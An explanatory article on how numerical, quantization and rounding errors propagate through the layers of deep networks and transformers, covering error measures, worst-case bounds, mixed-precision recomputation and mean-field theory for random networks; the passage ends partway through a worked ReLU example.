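# How errors propagate across the layers of deep neural networks, and how far they can be predicted analytically

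## What an error between layers is and how it is measured

A deep neural network is a chain of simpler functions, called layers. Each layer takes in a vector of numbers, multiplies it by matrices of learned weights, applies a nonlinear function and passes a new vector to the next layer. The network's vector for an input after a given layer is called the hidden state at that layer. Because each layer works on the output of the one before, later layers can stretch, shrink or turn an early error, and they add errors of their own. Researchers who study error propagation try to determine how large the error is at the output and how much of it they could have calculated beforehand.

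Errors between layers matter in practice because people routinely run inexact networks. To save memory, engineers often store the weights of a large language model with 4 bits each instead of 16, so every layer of the copy computes something slightly different from the original. These copies usually work, but it is much less settled why they work and when they will stop working.

### Blocks and the residual stream

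Most of the recent evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words). A table gives each token a starting vector, and a stack of blocks then modifies that vector. Each block has two parts: attention, which mixes in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the hidden state. The block computes an update and adds it:

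$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + u_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after block $\ell$, and $u_\ell$ is the sum of the two parts' outputs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call $h_\ell$ the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is the starting vector plus the outputs of all layers so far. They write that information in the stream persists until a later layer removes it. The same is true of an error.

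The network normalizes the hidden state before each part of the block. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the LLaMA models. Doubling the hidden state leaves the input to attention and the feed-forward part practically unchanged, so they respond to its direction and hardly at all to its length. The residual stream itself is not normalized, and its length can grow from block to block. After the last block, the network normalizes the hidden state once more, and an output matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

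### Hidden, source and inherited error

To speak of an error at all, one needs two runs: an undisturbed one with hidden states $h_\ell$ and a disturbed one with hidden states $\hat h_\ell$, both on the same input. The hidden error is the difference,

$$\Delta h_\ell = \hat h_\ell - h_\ell.$$

In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) feed both language models the same preceding tokens at every position. Otherwise, the two models would soon generate different texts, and the comparison would mix the error inside the network with the effect of different words.

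Errors enter a network in several ways. The mildest is ordinary rounding, which happens because a computer stores each number with limited precision, about three decimal digits in the 16-bit format FP16. Quantization rounds much more coarsely by storing weights or activations with fewer bits, and pruning sets a share of the weights to zero. Analog or faulty hardware adds noise that can change from run to run. Researchers also introduce errors when they replace components with approximations. For example, they may replace a hidden state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite the hidden state as a sum of a few learned feature directions.

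One kind of error arises without any intervention. A network can store more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite orthogonal, which researchers call superposition. Each active feature then interferes slightly with the others. The residual stream is crowded. Elhage and colleagues count about a hundred times as many neurons feeding into it by halfway through a 50-layer transformer as it has dimensions. Because there is no undisturbed run to compare with, researchers have to specify the ideal computation before they can study this error.

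A small error from any of these causes can be treated as a vector added to what a layer computes. For a layer with weights $W$ and input $x$, an error $dW$ in the weights has the same effect as adding the vector $dW\,x$ to $Wx$. *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks* (Labatie, 2019) uses this equivalence to connect sensitivity to weights with sensitivity to inputs.

The error in a block's output in the disturbed network comes partly from the block's own weights and partly from its input. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, separate the two with extra runs. They pass the exact hidden state through the quantized block to measure the source error, the part the block introduces. Then they pass the disturbed hidden state through the exact block to measure how the block changes the inherited error, the part that arrived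 from earlier layers. The two results do not quite sum to the total error, because in the disturbed run the quantized weights act on the disturbed input. Zhou and colleagues call the remainder the interaction error.

### The measures, and what each can hide

The obvious measure is the length of the hidden error, $\lVert\Delta h_\ell\rVert$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It misleads when one compares layers. Hidden states grow substantially with depth in trained transformers, as Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, so an error of length 5 may be ruinous in an early layer and trivial in a late one. Like most others in the field they divide by the length of the undisturbed state and work with the relative error

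$$r_\ell = \frac{\lVert\Delta h_\ell\rVert}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert}.$$

This solves the problem of scale, but it lets a few large entries dominate the measurement. In many language models, a few entries of the hidden state, or channels, are very large on certain tokens. Mao and colleagues report magnitudes of about 400 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, whose hidden states have 2,048 channels. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maxima around 8,000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B. If one channel is at 400 and the other 2,047 are around 1, the large channel holds nearly 99% of the energy (the squared length). Setting all the other channels to zero would then remove almost all the information the vector could carry about its token, but the relative error would be only 0.11.

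The angle between $h_\ell$ and $\hat h_\ell$, or its cosine, does no better on that example, where the cosine is 0.994. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports the same problem in Gemma models. In two of the three sizes, a single channel substantially inflated the cosine similarity between directions extracted in different languages, so the study sets that channel to zero before comparing any angles. A cosine close to 1 can also make the difference in direction seem smaller than it is, since a cosine of 0.98 corresponds to an angle of more than 11 degrees.

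Engineers know the same information as a signal-to-noise ratio. The noise-to-signal ratio is the energy of the error divided by the energy of the signal, which for a single hidden state is $r_\ell^2$. Its inverse, on a logarithmic scale, gives decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert h_\ell\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta h_\ell\rVert^2}.$$

A relative error of 0.2 is a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.04, which is a signal-to-noise ratio of 14 decibels. Halving the error adds 6 decibels. These figures depend on how the signal is defined. Labatie subtracts the average over inputs first, so only the variation between inputs counts as signal. This is arguably the better definition, because a large offset shared by every input doesn't help later layers distinguish between inputs.

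The method of averaging also matters a good deal. Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of quantized models of different sizes, within one model family and at the same number of bits, and checked whether the model with the higher signal-to-noise ratio had also kept more of its benchmark performance. When they computed the ratio per channel and took the 25th, 50th or 75th percentile, the two orderings agreed in 88–89% of pairs. When they pooled the energy of all channels and layers into one ratio, agreement fell to 47.7%, which is close to chance. A few tokens can distort an average just as a few channels can. Chen and colleagues leave about 0.28% of positions out of their error-growth statistics because extreme values there would dominate the means.

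Because a single measure can mislead, some researchers report several. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) state in *Chaos in reason* that no canonical distance exists for hidden states, and they use a set of measures. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) adds a known vector to the residual stream and tracks the cosine, the ratio of lengths and the projection of the error onto the added vector. The projection needs to be supplemented more than the other two, since it can fall to zero while the error persists in another direction.

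All of these measures look inside the network. A user only meets the output, and there the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original next-token probabilities $p$ and the disturbed ones $\hat p$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,\hat p) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{\hat p_k},$$

averaged over positions. It is zero only if the two agree exactly. It does not say how many decisions changed, however. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models and counted how often the most probable token changed. That rate followed total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) at a median ratio of 1.05. KL was less dependable. Across pairs of compressors tested on different models and texts, with flip rates at least 10% apart, KL gave the better mark to the one that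 changed more decisions in 11% of cases, and total variation did so in 1%.

Computing the KL divergence introduces rounding errors of its own, which are worst for the copies closest to the original model. The true value cannot be negative, but *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that PyTorch's standard routine, run in FP16 on two 8-bit copies of a Qwen2.5 model, returned negative values for 30.2% and 12.3% of the tokens and understated the mean by 19.0% and 4.4%.

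Benchmark accuracy is the coarsest measure. When Chen and colleagues rounded the block weights of Qwen3-32B, a 64-block model, to 4 bits, average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points, but the most probable next token changed at 8.3% to 12.7% of positions, depending on the text. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) explains that accuracy can stay the same while answers change because quantization turns right answers wrong and wrong answers right in nearly equal numbers. A model that diverges greatly from the original is therefore not necessarily worse, so *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) counts the gains and losses separately.

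### Splitting an error into length and angle

Relative error and angle are not independent of each other. Write $\rho$ for the ratio of lengths $\lVert\hat h_\ell\rVert/\lVert h_\ell\rVert$ and $\theta$ for the angle between the two vectors. The law of cosines gives $r_\ell^2 = 1 + \rho^2 - 2\rho\cos\theta$, and regrouping the terms gives the form in which Chen and colleagues state it:

$$r_\ell^2 = (\rho-1)^2 + 2\rho\,(1-\cos\theta).$$

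The first term comes from the change in length and the second from the change in angle. If the length stays the same, $\rho = 1$ and the first term vanishes, so a relative error of 0.2 means $\cos\theta = 0.98$, a turn of about 11.5 degrees. But a hidden state that points in the right direction and is 20% too long also has a relative error of 0.2.

The next normalization removes the extra length before it can affect attention or the feed-forward part, but the change in direction remains. The extra length also stays in the residual stream, where later updates of the usual size turn the longer vector less than they should. In the 4-bit Qwen3-32B, the angular term makes up 88.9% to 98.7% of the squared relative error, depending on the depth, so rounding weights mostly changes the direction of hidden states rather than their length.

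### The recurrence for a residual network

Subtract the undisturbed block equation from the disturbed one and the hidden errors obey

$$\Delta h_\ell = \Delta h_{\ell-1} + \Delta u_\ell,$$

where $\Delta u_\ell$ is the error in the block's update. Taking squared lengths on both sides yields

$$\lVert\Delta h_\ell\rVert^2 = \lVert\Delta h_{\ell-1}\rVert^2 + \lVert\Delta u_\ell\rVert^2 + 2\,\langle\Delta h_{\ell-1},\Delta u_\ell\rangle.$$

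The squared error after a residual layer equals the squared error before it, plus the squared error of the layer's update, plus twice the inner product of the incoming error and the update's error. This holds exactly for any residual network and for an error of any size or cause. Because it is an identity, it can be used to predict the new error only when those three terms are known.

The last term can greatly change the size of the final error. Take 64 blocks, each with an update error of length 1. If every new error is orthogonal to the accumulated error, the inner products are zero, the squared lengths add to 64, and the final error has length 8. If all the errors point the same way, their lengths add and the final error has length 64. If the inner products are negative and cancel half of the sum of squared lengths over the whole stack, the final squared length is 32 and the error has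 length of about 5.7.

A small tilt is enough to produce the last result. Near the end of the stack the accumulated error has length 5.7, and to cancel half of a unit of new energy, the update error needs a cosine of only −0.044 with the accumulated error, an angle of 92.5 degrees instead of 90. The cosine between random directions in 5,000 dimensions typically strays from zero by about 0.014, so this would be a real bias, but too small to notice by looking at one block. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) leaves out the cross term. It writes the error of a quantized transformer as a sum over blocks and adds up the variances, which treats the errors as orthogonal. That is wrong for trained models, where Chen and colleagues find that update errors tend to point against the inherited error, a tendency they call counteraction.

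### What a prediction has to know

The update error $\Delta u_\ell$ is not a given either. It contains the block's source error and also the block's response to its wrong input, which depends on everything that went wrong earlier. Zhou and colleagues make this dependence explicit by writing $N_\ell$ for the noise-to-signal ratio after block $\ell$:

$$N_\ell = G_\ell\,N_{\ell-1} + Q_\ell + D_\ell.$$

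$Q_\ell$ is the source error as a noise-to-signal ratio. $G_\ell$ is the gain, the factor by which the block multiplies the energy of the inherited error, measured relative to the signal. $D_\ell$ collects the interaction error and the overlaps between the parts. Without $D_\ell$, a source error's contribution at the output is its original size multiplied by the gains of all later blocks. Over 63 later blocks, the relative energy of an error from the first block grows about 22-fold if each gain is 1.05 and shrinks to about 1/25 if each gain is 0.95.

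A block's gain depends on the direction of the incoming error as well as on the block itself. For a very small error, the block acts through its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input, and a matrix stretches some directions more than others. The gain that Zhou and colleagues measure is therefore the gain for the errors that actually reached the block. Part of the angle problem also affects this gain, which falls when the block's response opposes the inherited error.

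An analytical prediction therefore needs the sizes of the source errors, the gains and the angles. The sizes are easy to compute block by block on exact inputs. Most of the work in this field concerns how far the gains and angles can be derived without running the disturbed network, and four kinds of evidence bear on this question. A theorem, such as the bound in *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026), covers every network that meets its assumptions, but a worst-case theorem has to allow for errors that all line up. Random-network theory, as in Labatie's paper, replaces the weights with random draws and calculates the typical growth of errors. It can be very accurate for a network at the start of training, but that does not establish whether it carries over to trained weights. In an injection experiment, the researcher chooses the error. Jing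 and colleagues add random noise of a set relative size to the output of one layer and record the relative error at every later layer, which isolates propagation from new source errors, though only for noise of that size and kind. Measurements on a working model, like those of Chen and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues, capture the real errors with their real angles, but they require running the disturbed network first, so a recurrence filled in with measured terms is not yet a prediction.

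## Worst-case bounds from rounding-error analysis

Numerical analysts studied how small errors grow in long calculations well before anyone trained deep networks. They usually put an upper limit on the error of each elementary operation and follow that limit through the whole calculation. For a network, this gives a proven limit on the final error, computed from the weights and the precision. For a trained language model, however, that limit is far too large to be useful.

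### Rounding in a single operation

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of binary digits, the mantissa. The standard model says that each operation, after rounding, is exact up to a small factor:

$$\mathrm{fl}(x \circ y) = (x \circ y)(1+\delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u.$$

Here $\circ$ is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and $\mathrm{fl}$ marks the computed value. The unit round-off $u$ is $2^{-\mu-1}$ for a format with $\mu$ mantissa bits. It is about 0.00000006 in the 32-bit format FP32, 0.0005 in FP16 and 0.004 in BF16, a 16-bit format with 7 mantissa bits. The model does not cover overflow, where a number is too large for the format.

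The forward error is the difference between the computed result and the exact one, so for a layer of a network it is the hidden error. (Backward error analysis asks how far one would have to change the inputs or weights to make the computed result exact.)

Most of a network's arithmetic consists of inner products, which are sums of products $w_i x_i$. For $k$ terms, the forward error is at most about $k\,u\sum_i |w_i x_i|$, provided that $ku$ is well below 1. With 1,000 terms, $ku$ is 0.00006 in FP32 but 3.9 in BF16, where the bound is no longer informative. This is one reason engineers commonly store the numbers in a short format but add their products in a longer one.

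### The product bound

To follow an error from block to block, one needs a limit on how strongly each block can respond to it. The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest $K$ for which

$$\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert \le K\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

holds for every pair of inputs. If a block's update has the constant $K_\ell$, an inherited error of length 1 can change that update by at most $K_\ell$.

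Let the block's source error have length at most $e_\ell$. A sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, so the recurrence for residual networks gives

$$\lVert\Delta h_\ell\rVert \le (1+K_\ell)\,\lVert\Delta h_{\ell-1}\rVert + e_\ell.$$

The 1 is there because the residual stream carries the inherited error forward unchanged. Applying the inequality block after block gives the bound that *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* proves for quantized networks:

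$$\lVert\Delta h_L\rVert \le \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} e_\ell \prod_{m=\ell+1}^{L}(1+K_m).$$

The interaction error needs no separate term, because the proof uses the Lipschitz constant of the quantized block rather than the exact one.

For a network of 64 blocks, each with $K = 0.1$ and a source error of length $e$, the bound is $e\,(1.1^{64}-1)/0.1$, or about 4,450 $e$. The first block's error may grow 405-fold, and the first seven blocks account for nearly half of the bound. If the errors were aligned and no block amplified them, they would add up to only 64 $e$. With $K = 1$, the bound is about $1.8\times10^{19}\,e$.

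### A bound for a whole transformer

For real blocks, $K$ is not known in advance. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, derived one from the weights, part by part, and combined the results into a bound for a complete transformer. They allowed four different precisions, one each for the rounded inputs of matrix products, adding up the products, nonlinear functions and storing the residual stream. To keep the formulas readable, they left out bias terms and assumed that all blocks are alike.

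Attention is the hard part. An error in its input changes the values that attention copies from other tokens, and it also changes how much attention each token gets. The limit that Budzinskiy and colleagues obtain for attention's response, using matrix norms, is

$$\lVert W_O\rVert\,\max_h\,\lVert W_{V,h}\rVert\left(1 + \frac{2\,\lVert W_{Q,h}\rVert\,\lVert W_{K,h}\rVert}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\,\lVert X\rVert^2\right).$$

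The value and output weights, $W_{V,h}$ and $W_O$, determine what attention copies into the residual stream. The query and key weights, $W_{Q,h}$ and $W_{K,h}$, determine the attention scores of head $h$, one of several attention mechanisms that run in parallel, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the dimension of the head's vectors. $\lVert X\rVert$ is the size of the largest token vector. Large value and output weights scale up the whole expression. Large query and key weights raise the second term, since they make the distribution of attention more sensitive to its input. The bound does not depend on the length of the text. It is a considerable improvement on an earlier length-independent bound, which had a factor exponential in $\lVert X\rVert^2$.

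Normalization keeps $\lVert X\rVert$ bounded, but it also adds sensitivity to error, because an error of fixed length changes the direction of a short hidden state more than that of a long one. The bound therefore needs a lower limit on the length of the hidden state. Budzinskiy and colleagues assume that after $m$ parts (counting attention and feed-forward parts separately) this length is at least $c\,m^{\upsilon}$, with $\upsilon$ between 0 and 1. Part $m$ then multiplies the inherited error by at most $1+\chi m^{-\upsilon}$, where the constant $\chi$ combines the weight norms and is inversely proportional to $c$.

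The error bound now depends on how fast the residual stream grows. In a model with $L$ blocks, and so $2L$ parts, the bound grows like $e^{2\chi L}$ if the stream's length may stay constant ($\upsilon = 0$). If the length grows at least like the square root of depth, which is typical early in training, the exponent falls to $2\chi\sqrt{2L}$. If it grows in proportion to depth, an early error is amplified by only a power of the depth, $(2L)^{\chi}$.

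GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 blocks, or 96 parts. With $\chi = 1$, the theorem limits the growth of an error from the first part to a factor of $4\times10^{28}$ in a stream of constant length, about five million under square-root growth, and 48.5 under proportional growth.

Smaller weights would also reduce the amplification. It stays bounded at any depth if $\chi$ shrinks in proportion to $1/(2L)$, but weights that small impede training. GPT-2 scaled the initial weights that write into the residual stream by $1/\sqrt{2L}$, which is enough under square-root growth, and most later models do the same.

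### What GPT-2 did

Budzinskiy and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-2 XL, with trained and with random weights. They ran the model in FP32 on 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens and treated the results of a 64-bit (FP64) run as exact. They measured each error by its largest entry.

They computed the weight norms in the bound before looking at any error. The norms were so large that $\chi$ is far above 1 in both models, and the trained model's were 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude larger than the random one's. If one allows for the very large channels of trained models, only the weights attached to those channels matter much. This closes part of the gap, but not nearly enough. The paper calls the bound "practically vacuous" for the observed weights.

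The theory predicted the form of the growth more accurately, at least in the random model, where the error grew more slowly than exponentially, as expected. The logarithm of the error grew roughly as depth to the power 0.24, and the bound allowed a power of 0.4. In the trained model, the absolute error grew exponentially, though slowly, whereas the theory had predicted growth as a power of depth. Budzinskiy and colleagues attribute the mismatch to weights whose size changes with depth, contrary to the assumption that all blocks are alike. That seems plausible, but the simplified theorem still gets the form of the growth wrong for the trained model, which is the one people would actually use.

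One prediction did hold for both models. It concerns what happens when all the weights that write into the residual stream are multiplied by the same number. If the stream's length changes in proportion, the constant $c$ does too, and the change cancels out of $\chi$. The absolute error should then scale with the stream, and the relative error should stay the same. In the random model, the absolute error did scale in proportion. In the trained model, the proportionality broke down between multipliers of 2 and 5, where the residual stream also switched to a different pattern of growth, and returned above 5. So a bound that is useless as a numerical estimate can still help identify which changes to a model matter for its stability.

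### Why the bounds are so loose

The product bound assumes the worst case at every step. The total error reaches the bound only if each source error points in the same direction as the accumulated error and each block adds to that error as much as its Lipschitz constant permits. A Lipschitz constant has no sign, so a block that reduces an error can have the same constant as one that enlarges it.

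If each update in the 64-block example is $0.1\,h$, the inherited error grows by 10% per block, and aligned source errors reach the full bound of 4,450 $e$. If each update is instead $-0.1\,h$, the Lipschitz constant is still 0.1 and the bound is unchanged, but each block removes a tenth of the inherited error, and the final error is just under 10 $e$. The counteraction that Chen and colleagues measured shows that trained language models behave partly like the second case, and no bound built from Lipschitz constants alone can account for this.

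Matrix norms loosen the bound more. Budzinskiy and colleagues use a norm that adds up the absolute values of the weights in a row. This gives the correct worst case, in which every entry of the error has the same sign as its weight. For a row of 1,600 equal-sized weights, the width of GPT-2 XL, matching signs give a sum 40 times as large as random signs typically do. One such factor would be tolerable, but the bound multiplies similar factors across successive matrices, even though an error that one matrix has stretched to the maximum will rarely reach the next in that matrix's worst direction.

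Knowing something about the data can tighten the bounds on individual steps. Softmax sums one exponential per earlier token, so its worst-case rounding error grows with the length of the text. But in trained models, attention often puts most of its weight on a few tokens, frequently the first ones. Terms that are tiny next to the running sum are lost to rounding, and Budzinskiy and colleagues prove that a much smaller effective length can then replace the full length in the bound.

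### Treating rounding errors as random

A less pessimistic approach keeps the standard model but treats each $\delta$ as a random number. If the errors are independent and have mean zero, positive and negative ones partly cancel, so the size of a sum of $k$ errors typically grows like $\sqrt{k}$. For an inner product of 10,000 terms, the factor in front of $u$ falls from 10,000 to around 100.

Stochastic rounding satisfies the assumption by design, at least approximately. It rounds up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average result is correct. Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, quote the resulting bound for matrix products, which has $\sqrt{k}$ in place of $k$ and holds with high probability.

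Ordinary rounding to the nearest number offers no such guarantee. If 1 is added to a BF16 sum 1,000 times, starting from 0, the sum stops at 256 instead of reaching 1,000, because 257 needs one more bit of precision than the format has and rounds back down. The last 744 additions all have errors of the same sign and size, so the errors don't cancel. Training can have the same problem because it adds small updates to much larger weights.

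Treating rounding errors as random also tightens the bound less across layers than within a single sum. In the 64-block example, suppose the source errors of different blocks are independent with mean zero, but keep the worst-case factor of 1.1 per block. The squares of the error sizes then add up, rather than the sizes themselves, so the typical final error is at most about 970 $e$ instead of 4,450 $e$. The source errors $e$ may also be much smaller under this assumption. But most of the amplification remains, because it comes from the worst-case factor per block, not from the assumption about rounding. Removing it requires knowing how a block is likely to respond to an error, but according to Budzinskiy and colleagues, rigorous stochastic-rounding analysis of nonlinear functions is still in its early stages and depends on extra probabilistic assumptions.

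### Using the local part of the analysis

Error analysis has been more useful for deciding where in a network precision is worth paying for. El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, give each entry of a hidden state its own error bound instead of one bound for the whole vector. An inner product is sensitive when large terms cancel, and its condition number expresses this as

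$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_i |w_i x_i|}{\left|\sum_i w_i x_i\right|}.$$

If the positive terms add up to 100 and the negative ones to −99, the result is 1 and $\kappa$ is 199. Errors of 0.1% in the terms can then change the result by almost 20%.

The activation function after the inner product also has a condition number. For ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, it is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. The relative error a layer introduces in each entry is proportional to the product of the two condition numbers, so low precision is enough for entries where this product is small.

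The full theorem again multiplies an early error by the worst condition numbers of all later layers. El arar and colleagues leave this factor out of their algorithm because it is hard to compute. The algorithm first calculates a whole layer in FP8, an 8-bit format, and uses the result to estimate the condition numbers $\kappa$. Calculating the numerator of $\kappa$ exactly would take as much computation as the layer itself, so they replace it with a constant, since it varies much less than the denominator. The algorithm then uses FP16 to recompute the entries whose estimated condition numbers exceed a threshold, and rounds them back to FP8 for the next layer.

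They simulated this on small networks of 3, 5 and 8 layers that classify images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or clothing (Fashion MNIST), with 10,000 test images each. With ReLU, between 77% and 90% of the condition numbers were zero, depending on the network and dataset. The algorithm never recomputed more than a quarter of the inner products, and at a low enough threshold it was as accurate as using FP16 throughout. If FP8 takes half as much compute as FP16, the algorithm needs at most 75% of the compute of running everything in FP16. The results were weaker with tanh, a smooth activation function. Recomputing about 30% of the inner products saved 20% of the compute, and accuracy was between that of FP8 and FP16.

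Budzinskiy and colleagues applied the idea to transformers in LAMP (look-ahead mixed precision). Because worst-case bounds on the global error grow exponentially with depth, they try to control the local error at each step instead. Their method selects the values whose errors the next operation will amplify most. Ideally it would consider amplification by the entire rest of the network, but that would take too much computation.

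They applied it to attention scores, the inner products of queries and keys that go into softmax. For a score $y_j$ that softmax turns into the probability $z_j$, the rule is to recompute if

$$2\,z_j(1-z_j)\,|y_j| > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a chosen threshold. A score of 4 with probability 0.5 gives 2. The same score with probability 0.001 gives 0.008, and with $\tau = 0.1$ it can stay in low precision. If attention has settled on a single token, nothing needs recomputing.

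The test again used GPT-2 XL, on 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Attention scores were computed in a simulated format with few mantissa bits, and everything else ran in FP32. Recomputing 0.3% of the scores in FP32 reduced the KL divergence from the all-FP32 model by a factor of 12. Recomputing 1.6% reduced it by a factor of 83, and recomputing 7.6% by a factor of 385.

Two controls support these results. Recomputing the same number of randomly chosen scores had no effect. Recomputing the scores with the highest condition number $\kappa$ did not help either, since $\kappa$ measures cancellation within the inner product but does not account for the softmax that follows. The size of an error where it arose was evidently a poor predictor of the harm it did, even one operation later.

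The practical gain is less certain. On WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia text, computing scores with 4 mantissa bits raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) only from 17.41 to 17.52. A simplified version of the rule lowered it to 17.45 by recomputing 5.7% of the scores. There are no running times, because current chips do not support the required low-precision sums.

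### Inputs that an average leaves out

Measured errors are mostly averages or percentiles over ordinary text, so they are a poor guide to the error on an input chosen to make it large. Anyone with access to a model can search for such an input by running the model at two precisions and repeatedly changing the input to increase the difference between the outputs. Budzinskiy and colleagues cite earlier work that used backward error analysis to design adversarial attacks on feedforward networks, meaning small, deliberate changes that make a network fail. In the LAMP experiments, the method worked equally well on sequences whose tokens had been shuffled. This is only a mild test, because shuffled text is unusual but was not selected to cause large errors.

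This is the best argument for worst-case bounds, since a valid bound also covers inputs that nobody has tried. But the transformer bound has two conditions. The hidden states must stay above a certain length, which depends on the input, and an attacker could try to violate this condition. Terms proportional to the square of the unit round-off $u$ must also be negligible, because the bound does not give their exact size. They are harmless in FP32, but in the FP8 format that El arar and colleagues used, with 3 mantissa bits, $u$ is 1/16, and with amplification factors this large the squared terms may matter. Even where both conditions hold, the bound allows an early error to grow by a factor of $10^{28}$, so it does not rule out any output that an attacker might want.

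## Average-case predictions for random networks

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers drawn from a distribution chosen by the engineer, so we can calculate how much a layer stretches a typical error instead of the worst possible one. The calculation uses mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics that replaces many interacting units with a few averages. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) developed it for deep networks in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) then used it in *Deep Information Propagation* to predict how deep a network can be and still train.

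### The signal in a wide random layer

Both papers start from a fully connected network without residual connections. Neuron $i$ of a layer takes a weighted sum over all $n$ neurons of the previous layer:

$$z_i^{\ell} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\,\phi(z_j^{\ell-1}) + b_i.$$

The activation function is $\phi$, and $n$ is the width of the network. The weights come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/n$, and the biases $b_i$ from one with variance $\sigma_b^2$. Dividing the weight variance by $n$ keeps the weighted sum of inputs about the same size in wide and narrow layers.

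Each $z_i$ is a sum of many random terms. The weights of a layer are independent of everything that happened in earlier layers, so these terms are uncorrelated and their sum is Gaussian. Every neuron also has its own weights, which means that the $n$ sums in a layer behave like $n$ separate draws from one bell curve. Its mean is zero, so its variance $q$ describes the whole layer. The variance in the next layer depends only on the average of $\phi^2$ over that bell curve,

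$$q_\ell = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt{q_{\ell-1}}\,\zeta)^2\big] + \sigma_b^2,$$

where $\zeta$ is a standard Gaussian variable. Poole and colleagues compared this recursion with simulated networks of 1,000 neurons per layer, using tanh as the activation function. The two agreed well, and $q$ often settled at a fixed value $q^*$ within four layers.

### The correlation recursion and the average gain

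To follow an error, take the disturbed and the undisturbed run through the same random network and let $c_\ell$ be the correlation between their hidden states, which here is the cosine of the angle between them. Once both runs have reached the variance $q^*$, the correlation follows its own recursion:

$$c_\ell = \frac{1}{q^*}\Big(\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(u_1)\,\phi(u_2)] + \sigma_b^2\Big).$$

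Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ are Gaussian variables with variance $q^*$ and correlation $c_{\ell-1}$. For two vectors of equal length, the squared relative error is $2(1-c)$, so the recursion predicts the relative error at every layer, whether it is small or large.

Identical inputs give identical outputs, so a correlation of 1 always stays at 1. Just below 1, the slope of the recursion decides what happens:

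$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,\zeta)^2\big].$$

Each layer multiplies a small $1-c$ by $\chi$. (This is the usual symbol, and it has nothing to do with the constant $\chi$ in the transformer bound.)

The same number, $\chi$, is the average factor by which a layer multiplies the squared length of a small error. If $v$ is a small error in $z$, the next layer changes by $W$ times the vector with entries $\phi'(z_j)v_j$. Each entry of this change has variance $\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}\sum_j \phi'(z_j)^2 v_j^2$. Summing the variances of all $n$ entries and replacing $\phi'^2$ by its average gives an expected squared length of $\chi\lVert v\rVert^2$, which does not depend on the direction of $v$. An error that is independent of the weights is very unlikely to lie along the direction that the matrix stretches most, and this removes most of the overestimate in the product bound.

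If $\chi$ is below 1, small errors die out, and the network is in the ordered phase. If $\chi$ is above 1, it is in the chaotic phase, where small errors grow until the correlation settles at some value below 1. The boundary $\chi = 1$ is the edge of chaos. How quickly a small error grows or shrinks depends on the depth scale

$$\xi = \frac{1}{|\ln\chi|},$$

the number of layers over which its energy changes by a factor of $e$, about 2.7.

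A random network can't suppress errors without also losing information about its input, because the same recursion describes both an error and a difference between two inputs. In the ordered phase, a network that shrinks a 1% error also shrinks a real 1% difference between two images, and after enough layers all inputs give the same output. The ordered phase is therefore not ideal for running a network at low precision.

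### Two worked cases

ReLU sets half of a symmetric bell curve to zero, so the average of $\phi^2$ is $q/2$ and the average of $\phi'^2$ is 1/2. In a ReLU network without biases and with $\sigma_w^2 = 2.2$, the energies of the signal and of a small error therefore both grow by a factor of 1.1 per layer, or 117-fold in 50 layers. The relative error stays the same to first order, but someone who measured only the length of the hidden error would wrongly conclude that the network is chaotic.

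For errors of ordinary size the next order matters too. In a bias-free ReLU network, each layer reduces a small angle $\theta$ between the two hidden states to about $\theta - \theta^2/(3\pi)$. Over many layers this adds up to

$$\frac{1}{\theta_\ell} = \frac{1}{\theta_0} + \frac{\ell}{3\pi}.$$

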